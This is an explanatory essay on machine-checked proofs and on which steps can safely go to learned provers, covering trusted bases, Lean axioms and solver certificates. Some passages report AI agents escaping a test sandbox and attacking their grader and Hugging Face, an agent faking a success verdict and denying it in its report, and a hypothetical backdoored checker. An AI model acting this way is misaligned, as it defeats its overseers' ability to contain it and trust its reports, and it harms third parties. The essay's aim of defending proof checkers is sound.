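# Delegating parts of a formal proof to learned tools, and defending proof checkers against them

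## What a machine-checked proof consists of and what it asks us to trust

A formal proof is a proof written in a language with an exact grammar and a short, fixed list of permitted steps. Mathematicians use such proofs to establish theorems, and engineers use them to show that a program or a chip does what its designers intended. Most people write them with a proof assistant, which is software that checks statements and proofs written in a formal language. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are widely used proof assistants.

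Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. No general procedure can decide whether a given statement has a proof, but a program can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, name this as the basis of machine-checked proof. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects candidate proofs by fixed rules. A proposer produces the candidates. It can be a person, a search program, or a learned component, meaning a tool whose behaviour comes from training, such as a neural network that writes proofs. If the checker works correctly, an unreliable proposer wastes time but cannot get a false statement accepted. How reassuring this is depends on exactly what the checker checks and what a reader must still trust.

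The question has become pressing because learned tools now write proofs that nobody reads. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives its length as 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its unreleased tools had helped solve part of another famous open problem, reportedly using 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. Proofs were already going unread in bulk a little before this. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and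 colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2025 people and automated provers had together settled 22,028,942 questions about which algebraic laws imply which others, and that Lean checked all the answers.

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) considers a reader who receives some computer files along with the assurance that they prove Fermat's last theorem. He distinguishes two questions. "Is it a theorem?" concerns whether the files contain a correct derivation in the stated logic, and "What theorem is it?" concerns whether the formal statement means what the sender claims. A machine can answer the first question but not the second, because the second involves comparing a formal statement with an informal claim.

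### One small program, from request to running machine

Suppose the secretary of a sports league needs to know how many matches to schedule if each of n teams plays every other team once. Let the teams join one at a time. The first finds nobody to play, the second finds one opponent, and the last finds n − 1. The total is 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1), and a short loop computes it:

```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
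    s := s + i
    i := i + 1
return s
```

The claim to prove is that the loop returns n(n − 1)/2, so that four teams play six matches.

The first stage turns the secretary's request into a formal statement of what the program should do, called a specification, and the definitions that the statement uses. In Lean, a programmer would write the loop as a function, say sumBelow, and state that for every natural number n, 2 × sumBelow(n) = n × (n − 1). The doubling avoids division, which rounds down on Lean's natural numbers. If each pair of teams in fact plays twice, home and away, the right total is twice as large and the specification is wrong. No later stage can catch that mistake, since they all start from the formal statement.

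The proof also needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time execution reaches the loop's test. A good one here is that 2s = i(i − 1) and i ≤ n. It holds at the start, when s and i are both 0. One pass through the loop replaces s by s + i, and 2(s + i) = i(i − 1) + 2i = (i + 1)i, which is the same equation with i + 1 in place of i. When the loop stops, i equals n, so the invariant gives the claim. Finding the invariant takes some ingenuity, but checking it takes only a line of algebra, which can be a separate lemma.

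The user, or a learned component in the user's place, then writes a proof script, which is a list of commands called tactics. A tactic takes a goal and either proves it or replaces it with smaller goals. One tactic might set up an induction on the number of passes, and another might do the algebra.

The elaborator is the part of the proof assistant that turns what the user wrote into fully explicit terms. It settles what the text leaves open, such as whether "2" means a natural number or a real one. It also runs tactics, which are metaprograms, or code that executes inside the proof assistant while it processes a file and can build or change terms. The elaborator outputs the explicit statement and a proof term. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so the proof term for the loop is a function that takes any n and returns a proof of the equation for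 that n. The induction appears in this term as an application of a fixed rule, the recursor of the natural numbers, to a case for zero and an inductive step.

The kernel, the part of the proof assistant that makes the final check on every proof, receives these terms. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn's guide for people who want to write their own Lean checker, describes the decisive step. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and tests whether that type equals, up to computation, the theorem the user stated. If it does, later proofs may use the theorem.

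The last two stages use only the function, not the proof. Lean's compiler translates sumBelow into C, a second compiler translates the C into machine code, and the secretary's computer runs it. The theorem is about natural numbers of unlimited size. If someone rewrote the loop by hand with 32-bit unsigned numbers, the theorem about sumBelow would still be true, but the new loop would give wrong totals from n = 92,683 onwards, where the sum first exceeds what 32 bits can hold.

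### Two designs that make the proof finder irrelevant

Robin Milner's first proof checker, Stanford LCF (1972, for "Logic for Computable Functions"), kept every proof in memory on a machine with about one megabyte. Paulson (2012), in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*, quotes a complaint from the preface to the manual for its successor, Edinburgh LCF: "large proofs tended to clog up the working space". Users also couldn't add to the fixed set of proof commands. Gordon, who joined Milner's team in 1975, describes in *From LCF to HOL* how Edinburgh LCF dealt with both problems. It stored theorems and discarded their proofs, like a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out earlier steps to make room.

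If proofs are discarded, a faulty command might report a theorem that it never proved. Milner prevented this by making "theorem" an abstract data type in a new programming language, ML. Ordinary code can pass values of such a type around but cannot construct them. The only predefined theorems are instances of the axioms, and only the logic's inference rules return new ones. ML's type checker rejects any program that tries to obtain a theorem another way. In this design, called the LCF design, only a small kernel can create theorems, and all other code has to go through it.

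As Gordon (2015) explains in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning*, a tactic in Edinburgh LCF returns a list of subgoals and a function, called the validation, that turns theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the original goal. For the sum, an induction tactic would return the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1, and its validation would apply the induction rule to the two resulting theorems. If a careless programmer leaves out the case n = 0, the tactic appears to make progress, but its validation supplies only one theorem to a rule that needs two, and the rule fails. A bad tactic can waste the user's time or produce a different theorem from the one the user wanted. It cannot produce a non-theorem, so Milner could let users write any tactics they liked, "even invalid ones". A neural network that picks tactics today can make the same mistakes, but it cannot produce a non-theorem either.

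The second design keeps the proof. N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician behind the early Automath system, stressed that a proof may run to megabytes while the program that checks it stays small enough for a logician to inspect. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small, independent program can check its proofs. To meet the criterion, the assistant must output a certificate, an object that lets a checker confirm a claim without trusting whoever produced it. The certificate is the proof term or some other complete record of steps in the logic. The script can't serve as one because it consists of instructions to one particular tool. Lean users can export their proof terms to a file and run someone else's checker on it. ammkrn estimates that writing such a checker takes more than an afternoon but is feasible for an amateur.

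Pollack uses this design to answer a well-known attack on machine proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that a mathematical proof gains credibility gradually, as other mathematicians examine and reuse it, whereas a reader can only believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack accepts the first point but replies to the second that the community can examine the checker. Different people can read it, write rival versions and run them all on the same derivation. He wants readers to come to believe a proof-checking mechanism by understanding it, much as they would a proof. This only helps if the checker is shorter than the proofs, which has not always been so. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore about NQTHM, the prover Moore wrote with Robert Boyer. Moore said that until one especially long proof, the code was longer than all the proofs together, so a sceptic would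 have done better to read the proofs. Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* reports that the kernel of HOL Light, a later system in the LCF line, has fewer than 500 lines.

Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, insists that the two designs are alternatives. An LCF system supplies no certificate, so a sceptic has to trust its kernel and the type system of the language it is written in. A system that stores proofs uses more memory, but it lets the sceptic trust only the logic and a checker of their own. People often combine the two designs, and Pollack himself recommends building the small checker in the LCF style so that few of its lines are critical.

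Stored proofs also tend to leave out steps. A complete proof that sumBelow(1000) = 499,500 would list every pass through the loop. Systems such as Rocq and Lean omit that list and have the kernel run the computation, which makes proofs shorter but requires a larger checker. Lean's kernel, for example, contains optional extensions for fast arithmetic on large numbers, and anyone who uses them has to trust them too. Barendregt and Wiedijk concede that running computations in the kernel strains the requirement for a simple checker, but they think it is justifiable because the basic steps of computation are themselves simple.

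### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base of a result is everything whose failure could make an accepted result false. A component is "trusted" if the result depends on it in this way, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. The base for a theorem about sumBelow is smaller than the base for the number on the secretary's screen, a distinction ammkrn draws for Lean in general.

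| Stage | Trusted for the theorem? | Trusted for the running program? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and definitions | Yes; a person has to read them | Yes |
| Program text | No; a wrong program would not satisfy the theorem | No |
| Invariant, lemmas, tactics, learned proposer | No | No |
| Parser and elaborator | Yes, unless the user exports the proof and reads the statement back from the export | The same |
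| Proof term | No; the checker examines it | No |
| Logic and axioms | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel or external checker | Yes | Yes |
| Printer that displays the checked statement | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler, as applied to the loop | No | Yes |
| Operating system and hardware | Yes, while the checker runs | Yes, while the checker and the program run |

The rows marked "No" account for nearly all of the work and text. A reader of the loop's proof can skip the invariant. According to Pollack, a reader needs to read only the formal statement, the remaining assumptions, and the definitions the statement uses, directly or indirectly.

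A proof checker works on a data structure, but a person reads the text that a printer produces from it. If the printer has a fault, the person may approve a statement different from the one that was checked. Pollack complains that discussions of LCF systems often overlook the printer and treat the kernel as the only critical part.

He worries less about compilers and processors, at least those the checker itself runs on. Anyone can run the same checker under another compiler on another machine, and he finds it incredible that independent platforms would err in the same way. He would spend the effort on the checker's source code, because errors there do occur and would affect every platform. He admits that the justification is never complete. Engineers could verify the whole stack down to the processor, but that verification would be another formal proof too long to read, so it would need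 a trusted checker too. Below the processor's formal model there is only physics, which we know by experiment.

Designers of learned provers draw the boundary in the same place. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts an outline of a proof, a kernel expands the outline into precise obligations, and external solvers discharge some of these. The model and the solvers stay outside the trusted base. The paper first lists the kernel, the checker for the solvers' certificates and the store of accepted proofs as trusted. It later adds the code that translates obligations into the solvers' format, which it calls a common source of subtle errors.

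### Axioms and unfinished proofs

An axiom in Lean is a postulated constant. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* requires only that its stated type actually be a type. A user can therefore postulate something false, and the kernel will still correctly check everything that follows from it. Most Lean mathematics rests on three standard axioms. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The quotient axiom makes related elements equal once a construction has grouped them together. The axiom of choice picks an element from any type known to have one.

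Lean treats a missing proof in the same way. A user who has found the loop's invariant but not yet done the algebra can write "sorry" in place of the lemma's proof and carry on. The elaborator turns the word into a use of sorryAx, an axiom that proves any statement. Lean issues a warning, but the kernel accepts the file because it treats sorryAx like any other axiom. As Kyle Miller explains in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the record of a forum for Lean users, people regard this as an unfinished proof only by convention.

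The gap also affects every theorem that depends on the lemma. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* cautions that the editor will still show its check marks beside the main theorem about sumBelow if the "sorry" is in a lemma the theorem relies on. However, Lean tracks the axioms each theorem depends on, and a command prints them. If sorryAx is in the list, part of the proof is missing. If the list includes any other axiom beyond the standard three, trusting the theorem requires trusting that axiom too.

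One kind of entry in this list changes the table above. Suppose someone wants the exact value of sumBelow for n equal to a billion and has no general theorem to quote. The kernel would take very long to run a billion passes. Lean can instead compile the function, run it as machine code and admit the answer as an axiom. Up to version 4.28.0, this axiom appeared as Lean.trustCompiler; since version 4.29.0, the tactics that do this have introduced a separate axiom for each computation. External checkers cannot confirm such a step because they have no access to Lean's compiler. For these theorems, the proof's trusted base includes the compiler and any hand-written code that a library substitutes for a function during compilation.

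## A test for which steps may be delegated without audit

A proof assistant lets users ignore how a proof was found. The reasoning behind this applies to any problem whose proposed answers a program can check. It also helps sort the other steps of a formal development into those that need an audit and those that don't.

### Why an accepted answer can come from anywhere

Let R(a, w) mean that w is an answer to problem a. Suppose that R is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether R(a, w) holds in finitely many steps for any a and w. If the problem is to show that 8,051 is not prime, w could be 83, which can be checked with one division. If a is a theorem statement in Lean, w is a proof term and R is the kernel's type check. If a is a program, w can be an input and a number of steps, and R holds when running the program on that input for that many steps produces a forbidden result.

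A checker for R is sound if it accepts w only when R(a, w) holds, so any w that a sound checker accepts is an answer to a. This does not depend on who or what produced w, which could be a careful mathematician, a neural network that is wrong 999 times in 1,000, or someone who wants the checker to accept a falsehood.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, make this precise in a proposition they call Proposer Independence. They model the proposer as a computable function π, where π(a, k) is the k-th candidate it offers for problem a, and they allow it b(a) attempts. A procedure H tests the candidates in order. It answers "yes" at the first one that passes, and "no" if all b(a) of them fail. A variant, H∞, works the same way but never gives up. Let Y be the set of problems that have an answer. The proposition has four parts:

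- (a) H always finishes, while H∞ may run forever.
- (b) If H answers "yes", the problem has an answer, and the w that H found proves it.
- (c) If no program can decide which problems are in Y, then H answers "no" to infinitely many problems that do have an answer.
- (d) If the proposer would eventually offer every possible candidate, then H∞ finds an answer to every problem that has one and runs forever on the rest.

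Parts (a) and (b) follow from how H works. For (d), any candidate that passes has a finite position in the order, so H∞ eventually reaches it. Part (c) follows by contradiction. Suppose H wrongly answered "no" to only finitely many problems. Then a new program could store those problems in a table, answer "yes" to anything in the table, and otherwise run H. This program would never be wrong, so it would decide Y, which by assumption no program can do. The assumption holds for theorems, by a result that goes back to Alonzo Church in 1936.

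The proof of (c) assumes only that a program can compute π and that π always returns a candidate. It therefore applies both to a network trained on every proof ever written and to a program that lists all texts in alphabetical order. Training changes the order in which candidates arrive. In practice this can determine whether a proof is found within hours or never, but it does not make an unsuccessful search conclusive.

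Part (c) is weaker than it may look. Infinitely many errors can still be rare among the problems people care about. And if a bound on the search is known, H can try every candidate and correctly answer "no". For example, it can establish that 8,053 is prime by trying every possible divisor up to 89. But a user who receives only the word "no" from an unaudited tool can't tell whether it tried them all. This lack of anything to check is a more basic problem with delegating a "no" than undecidability is.

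### Claims about every case

A statement is Σ1 if it has the form "some w passes a decidable check" and Π1 if it has the form "every w passes a decidable check." The claim that a given sentence has a proof is Σ1, and one proof establishes it. The claim that the sentence has no proof is Π1, because it means that every candidate proof fails, and a list of failed candidates establishes it only if the list is complete.

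Safety claims are also Π1. Kang and Kim use the standard definition of a safety property, which is that something bad never happens, and that if it did, it would happen at an identifiable point in the run. To test one case, an engineer runs program P on input x for s steps and looks for the bad event. Calling P safe means claiming that the event doesn't occur for any x and any s. The claim has to cover every number of steps because a program may run for a week without trouble and then fail. Each test needs a step limit because otherwise it might never finish.

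The hand-written version of the league secretary's loop, which uses 32-bit numbers, gives wrong totals from n = 92,683 onwards. A tester who tries every n up to 90,000 would find no counterexample. A better proposer would try values of n that bring the total near the 32-bit limit, find 92,683 within seconds and return it as a witness. But when a proposer finds nothing, its output is the same whether the loop is correct or the proposer missed the bad case.

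A real computer has finite memory, so in principle an engineer could check every state it can reach, and a complete check would be a proof. Kang and Kim accept this but point out that a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states. A single kilobyte allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, far more than anyone can check.

Kang and Kim also treat assurance as all or nothing. A statement is assured if a derivation of it is available, and a system that has passed every test without one is at best a "lucky guesser". This follows from their definition, not from evidence about tests. An engineer who has run ten million random tests has learned something about how often the program fails on inputs like those. The strict view makes more sense in security, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging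 Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim note that OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

### How a "no" can come with a certificate

A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs with an invariant. Kang and Kim give the three conditions: the invariant holds in every initial state, every step of the program preserves it, and no state that satisfies it is a violation. Each condition concerns a single state or step, and induction on the number of steps extends the result to every run. For the secretary's loop, the invariant is 2s = i(i − 1) together with i ≤ n.

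Finding an invariant is a search for a witness, so a learned component can do it. If it finds one, the claim that no counterexample exists can be delegated, because the invariant can be checked. The search may fail, and some safe programs have no safety proof in a given theory. Undecidability rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, but it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular program.

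Designers of computer chips already work this way. A model checker is a program that searches a circuit's reachable states for a forbidden one. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the competition, which compares such programs, began in 2024 to require a certificate with every answer. A model checker that reports a circuit as unsafe must supply a run that reaches the forbidden state. One that reports a circuit as safe must supply a second circuit, called a witness circuit, with its own property. The certificate checker then tests five conditions. Three ensure that any bad run of the original circuit would also be a bad run of the witness circuit. The other two ensure that the witness circuit's property holds at the start and is preserved by every step, so no such run exists.

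Certificates added modest overhead. The winning tool solved 248 of the 319 problems, and checking all its certificates added 34% to the total time. The certificates were on average 1.74 times the size of the original circuit. Certificates remained mandatory for circuits described bit by bit under the 2025 rules on the competition's site, HWMCC.

The checker tests the five conditions with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a formula. A condition holds if the solver finds that no values break it, so this check also depends on a "no" answer. Anyone who distrusts the solver can demand a certificate for that answer, and Froleyks and colleagues report that SAT competitions have required one for almost a decade.

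*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives a small example of such a certificate. The problem has four clauses, "x or y", "x or not-y", "not-x or y", and "not-x or not-y", and the certificate has two steps. The first step derives x, because if x were false, the first clause would force y to be true and the second clause would then fail. The second step derives a contradiction. Since x is true, the third clause forces y to be true, and the fourth then fails. Each step names the clauses it uses, so the checker does no searching. Certificates for industrial problems are much longer, up to 4.6 gigabytes in Philipp's tests, but the checker does the same kind of work on them.

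Philipp built a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs. A solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" (no solution exists) or "optimal" (no better solution exists) counts only if a verified checker accepts its certificate. His tests found that the widely used solvers z3 and clasp sometimes reported "unsatisfiable" for problems that have solutions. The clasp maintainers fixed both defects he reported, and the z3 maintainers fixed two of the three he reported to them.

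### Four questions to ask of any step

These cases suggest four questions about any step that someone proposes to hand to a learned component or a program synthesiser, which is a tool that searches for a program meeting a given specification:

1. Does the step end in an object that a checker examines?
2. Does acceptance imply the property that people will rely on?
3. Can the output influence the checker, the statement or the report by any other route?
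4. What is lost if the tool fails or stalls?

A step can be delegated to a learned tool without audit if it meets four conditions. The tool's output includes an object that a checker verifies. The checker's acceptance of that object implies the required property. The output affects the proof in no other way. Finally, a failure by the tool can only waste time or miss some results.

Checking a proof is not enough if the proof is for a different problem. Philipp tested Sundance, a solver that produces proofs for program verification. It ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it could derive a contradiction from an assumption that no longer applied. Philipp's verified checker was right to accept the resulting proof, because it was valid for the problem Sundance had solved. Users can fix this by having the checker read the original problem itself and compare the proof with it.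 Sundance's maintainers also plan a fix.

The test includes the question about other routes of influence because Kang and Kim's proposition treats a candidate as a number, whereas a proof script can open a file or change another program. The Lean Language Reference warns that tactics and other metaprograms can perform arbitrary actions when they run, and that building a malicious library can compromise the user's machine. For choosing precautions, it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

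ANSSI and Inria, France's cybersecurity agency and national computer science institute, give similar warnings about Coq (now Rocq) in *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria Evaluations* (2021), a guide for people who submit or assess proofs in official security evaluations. They say that a trustworthy kernel is not enough, and that users must also consider which part of a question reaches the kernel and which part of the displayed answer the kernel has checked. A plugin, which is compiled code that extends Coq, can change data after the kernel has verified it. Coq also loads precompiled libraries without rechecking them, so someone could tamper with a file after Coq has produced it. ANSSI and Inria therefore require evaluators to recheck the stored files with a separate tool that loads no plugins.

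How much harm a failed search does depends on what people do when the tool finds nothing. A mathematician whose prover fails loses some computing time. Philipp likewise accepts that his checkers may reject a correct certificate, since this reduces the number of results he can certify but never certifies a false one. Kang and Kim point out that a failed search is more harmful in security, because the defender keeps relying on a system that the search has not shown to be safe.

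### Twelve common steps and one that is easy to forget

| Step | May a learned component do it unaudited? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting library lemmas that might help (premise selection) | Yes | A bad selection only makes the search slower or unsuccessful |
| Choosing the next tactic from a fixed set | Yes | The kernel checks the proof term that the tactics build |
| Proposing an invariant or an intermediate lemma | Yes | The final proof has to establish it before using it |
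| Writing a whole proof script | Yes, if it runs in isolation from the checker | A script can contain metaprograms that run arbitrary code |
| Writing a new tactic or plugin | Only in isolation, with a separate check of the stored proof | Plugin code can alter data after the kernel has checked it |
| Finding a counterexample | Yes | Running the program on it settles the matter |
| Reporting that no counterexample exists | Only with a certificate | A failed search looks the same whether or not a counterexample exists |
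| Translating a goal into a solver's format | No, unless a checker compares the two versions | A faulty translation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Writing a program for a fixed specification | Yes, but only for the properties in the specification | The proof covers nothing that the specification leaves out |
| Writing definitions or a specification | No | No checker can compare a formal statement with its author's intention |
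| Adding an axiom | No | The kernel accepts a false axiom as readily as a true one |
| Compiling the program | No, unless a tool verifies the output | The theorem is about the source program, not the machine code |
| Displaying the verdict | No | People act on the displayed text, whatever the checker decided |

As in the table, Kommuru and colleagues leave lemma selection outside their trusted base and pass the selected lemmas to the language model only as hints.

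Whether a step may be delegated without audit depends on the form of the tool's output as well as on the task. A neural network is safe when it only picks tactics from a list. If the same network writes its own scripts, it needs a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach), because someone's computer will run that code.

The row on writing programs is easy to misread as permitting more than it does. Philipp considers a proof checker whose specification requires only that it never accept a wrong certificate. An AI agent could write a checker that meets this specification but also rejects valid proofs whenever a secret trigger appears, or copies its input somewhere it shouldn't. He did not build either backdoor, and his argument rests on the wording of the specification. Requiring the checker to accept every valid certificate would exclude the first backdoor.

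Compilation can move from "no" to "yes" on this test if someone adds a check. This happened for seL4, an operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that, on some processor types, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

### What can still go wrong after a proof is accepted

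Suppose a checker has accepted a proof that a program is safe. Kang and Kim name four further conditions that must hold before anyone can conclude that the deployed system is safe. They say the remaining risk is that one or more of these conditions does not hold.

The checker must be sound. Because the checker is itself a program, this is another claim about every possible input, and testing the checker on a list of proofs cannot establish it. In 2026, AI systems found soundness bugs in Lean's kernel.

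For a safety claim, the theory in which the proof takes place only needs to be consistent. If the theory proved a false safety claim, some specific input would lead to a violation after a specific number of steps. The theory can verify any such run, so it would also prove that the program is unsafe and would contradict itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Kang and Kim still consider it worthwhile to rely on consistency, because each new program brings a new safety claim, whereas all proofs in the theory depend on the same consistency claim, which logicians have studied for a century.

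The definitions must mean what people think they mean. Otherwise, the result is a misformalisation, a formal statement that its author or reader misunderstands. A proof that a program meets a "no escape" specification is of little use if the specification leaves out one of the ways to escape.

The last of the four is the match between the mathematical model and the deployed system. A theorem in pure mathematics needs no such match, because nobody deploys it. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that had a registry for downloading software packages. The tests had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the real one could also be made to send requests of its own. Kang and Kim observe that a safety proof for the tested model would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape. The seL4 developers publish their assumptions about this match, including that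 about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct and that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the operating system.

Kang and Kim's list of four assumptions may be incomplete. In the strictest procedure that the Lean Language Reference recommends, a tool called comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and checks it outside. The reference lists what users must still assume after following this procedure. Three of the assumptions correspond to Kang and Kim's: the logic is sound, no bug affects all the checkers at once, and the theorem statement is not misleading. Two others, that the sandbox holds and that comparator itself works correctly, have no obvious place among the four. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, adds in its entry on comparator that the user must not have compiled the untrusted file beforehand. Compiling it may already have run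 hostile code on the machine that will do the checking.

Philipp's experiments suggest that these omissions matter. He planted defects in his own system to see which would let a false claim pass. His verified checker rejected every false certificate, but he found six gaps in the surrounding code and procedures. In one case, an AI agent altered the function that prints the verdict so that it could print success for a proof the checker had rejected. The agent wrote in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp closed this gap by freezing every file that contains such output code, using a tool that rejects any change to them. He cautions that his tests cover only attacks that someone thought to plant, so there may be other gaps.

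Anyone using Kang and Kim's list to protect a system should add a fifth entry for the path from the proposer's output through the checker to the person who reads the result. Their argument begins with the fact that a checker accepted a proof of a particular statement, and attacks on this path make it look as though that has happened when it has not. Kang and Kim lean towards a broader meaning of "checker" that would include the sandbox, the comparison tool and the printed message, since they treat the program that graded OpenAI's agents as a verifier and note that the agents attacked it before anything else. But these parts need different defences from the checker itself. A second checker with separate code is a good defence against a bug in the first, but it doesn't help if the untrusted proof has altered the statement that both of them read, or the program that reports their verdicts.

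## Steps a learned tool may do unaudited because the result is checked

Most of the work in a formal development is searching for proofs, invariants, programs or controller settings. A learned component can do all of this searching. The checker receives a different kind of output for each task, and the consequences of an error also differ.

### Searching for proofs

The smallest job is premise selection, where the tool lists library lemmas that might help. The kernel never receives the list, so a poor one can only lengthen the search or make it fail. Good lists are harder to produce in some fields than in others. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents for Prosa, a Rocq library of theorems about whether a computer meets its deadlines. A Prosa lemma applies only if its preconditions hold, and those depend on further preconditions, back to the basic assumptions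 about the tasks. One lemma with everything it relies on can fill several hundred lines, compared with at most about 20 in PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition mathematics.

In tactic choice, the tool outputs one command, and the proof assistant runs it and returns either an error or the remaining goals. For the secretary's loop, a tool might split the proof into the cases "n is even" and "n is odd", which is valid but makes neither case easier to prove than the original goal.

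ProsaBuddy writes whole proofs, so it has to plan. Its main agent breaks a hard lemma into subgoals and writes a skeleton proof in which each subgoal has the placeholder "admit", Rocq's equivalent of Lean's "sorry". If Rocq accepts the skeleton, the lemma follows from the subgoals, so the agent catches a faulty split before spending time on the parts. If a subgoal turns out to be false or too hard, the main agent revises the split, keeps the subgoals already proved and tries again. At the end it rechecks the assembled proof, and the system returns either a proof that Rocq accepts or a statement that it failed. Liu and colleagues tested it on 24 lemmas from the scheduling literature that were not in the library, and report that it clearly outperformed other Rocq provers and a general coding agent. They present it as relief from tedious detail and don't claim that it can replace the researcher.

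Proof repair starts from a proof that no longer works or has a gap. In the design by Kommuru and colleagues, the kernel reports which step failed and why, such as a missing lemma or a precondition that does not hold. The model edits only that step, and the other steps keep their cached results.

How well repair works depends heavily on the help the model gets. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, removed two cases from a Lean proof about a spacecraft with limited thrust and gave a coding agent a written plan for restoring them. All four attempts at one case failed. When the researchers also supplied the key algebraic identity, the agent proved both cases on its first attempts, in 84 and 94 seconds. They can't say why the identity helped, because two of the failed attempts already contained it. In a second experiment, the open-weight model gpt-oss received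 no plan and proved none of 11 missing parts in 88 calls. Three of its attempts were circular because they relied on a theorem that itself depended on the missing parts. The failures used up computing time, but no false theorem was accepted.

### Helper lemmas and helper definitions

Provers often add their own lemmas and definitions. A helper lemma is harmless to the main theorem because the kernel checks the lemma's proof. A misleading name doesn't affect the main proof, which can use only the lemma's formal content. But anyone who later cites the lemma as a separate result has to read its statement.

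Definitions need more care, since a definition is neither true nor false and the kernel has no proof of it to check. Suppose the tool defines tri(i) as i(i − 1)/2 to shorten the proof about the loop. The theorem mentions only sumBelow and ordinary arithmetic, so replacing tri by its formula throughout the proof would still leave a proof of the same theorem. A wrong formula might make the proof fail, but it can't change the theorem's meaning.

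The situation changes if the theorem depends on the helper. For example, a theorem might state that every team meets every other team in the schedule a program produces. A person defines "meets" to mean that some match in the schedule pairs the two teams, but leaves the tool to define "pairs". If the tool defines "pairs" so that it always holds, a schedule with a single match satisfies the theorem. A reader who looks up only the words in the theorem will miss the problem, because "pairs" is not one of them.

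The remedy is to list every definition the theorem uses, directly or through other definitions. A person must have read everything on that list, and the tool must not be able to change any of it. Any check for changes has to compare the terms that the elaborator produces, because new notation can change the meaning of text that looks the same.

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Trivet, a system that proves compiler optimisations correct. Trivet lets a language model add auxiliary lemmas freely, but accepts its proof only if the kernel passes it, no placeholder remains, it uses only the standard axioms, and the theorem and the two programs it compares are unchanged.

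### Guessing an invariant

For a loop, the tool outputs a statement about the program's variables, and the checker tests it at the start, across one pass and at the exit. For the secretary's loop, the guess is the invariant from the first example, s = i(i − 1)/2 with i ≤ n, and it passes all three tests. At the start, both sides of the formula are 0. One pass makes s equal to i(i − 1)/2 + i = (i + 1)i/2, as the formula requires for i + 1. The bound i ≤ n still holds after the pass because the loop continues only while i < n. At the exit, i ≥ n and the bound still holds, so i = n and s = n(n − 1)/2. With four teams, s takes the values 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 as i runs from 0 to 4.

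Now suppose the tool emits s = i(i + 1)/2 instead, again with i ≤ n. This is an easy mistake to make, since the formula would be right for a loop that increased i before adding it. The guess passes at the start, where both sides are 0. After one pass, however, s equals

i(i + 1)/2 + i = (i² + 3i)/2,

while the formula requires (i + 1)(i + 2)/2 = (i² + 3i + 2)/2. The two always differ by 1. The checker can return the starting state as a concrete failure: after the first pass, s is 0 and the formula demands 1. The guess fails at the exit as well, where it would give the secretary ten matches for four teams.

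The checks reject every false statement, but they also reject some true ones. The sum never equals 2 during any run, so "s is not 2" holds in every state the loop can reach. But the step check covers every state that satisfies the guess, including s = 1 with i = 1, which the loop never reaches. One pass from there gives s = 2, so the check fails. A tool that proposes this guess has to strengthen it until it rules out the unreachable states that make the check fail. The earlier guess is strong enough to do this.

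### Solver answers with and without a certificate

If a SAT solver reports that a formula has a solution, it can output the solution, and a checker substitutes the values into the formula. If it reports that there is no solution, it can output a refutation, commonly in a format called DRAT.

A DRAT file is a list of clauses to add to the formula or delete from it, ending with a clause that nothing can satisfy. To check an added clause, the checker usually assumes it is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. The earlier four-clause example derived x in this way, and "x" would be the first line of its file. DRAT also permits some clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't remove its last solution. LRAT, a later format, also lists the clauses that each step uses, as the four-clause certificate did, so its checker can be simpler.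 An untrusted tool can convert DRAT to LRAT, because a bad conversion fails the check.

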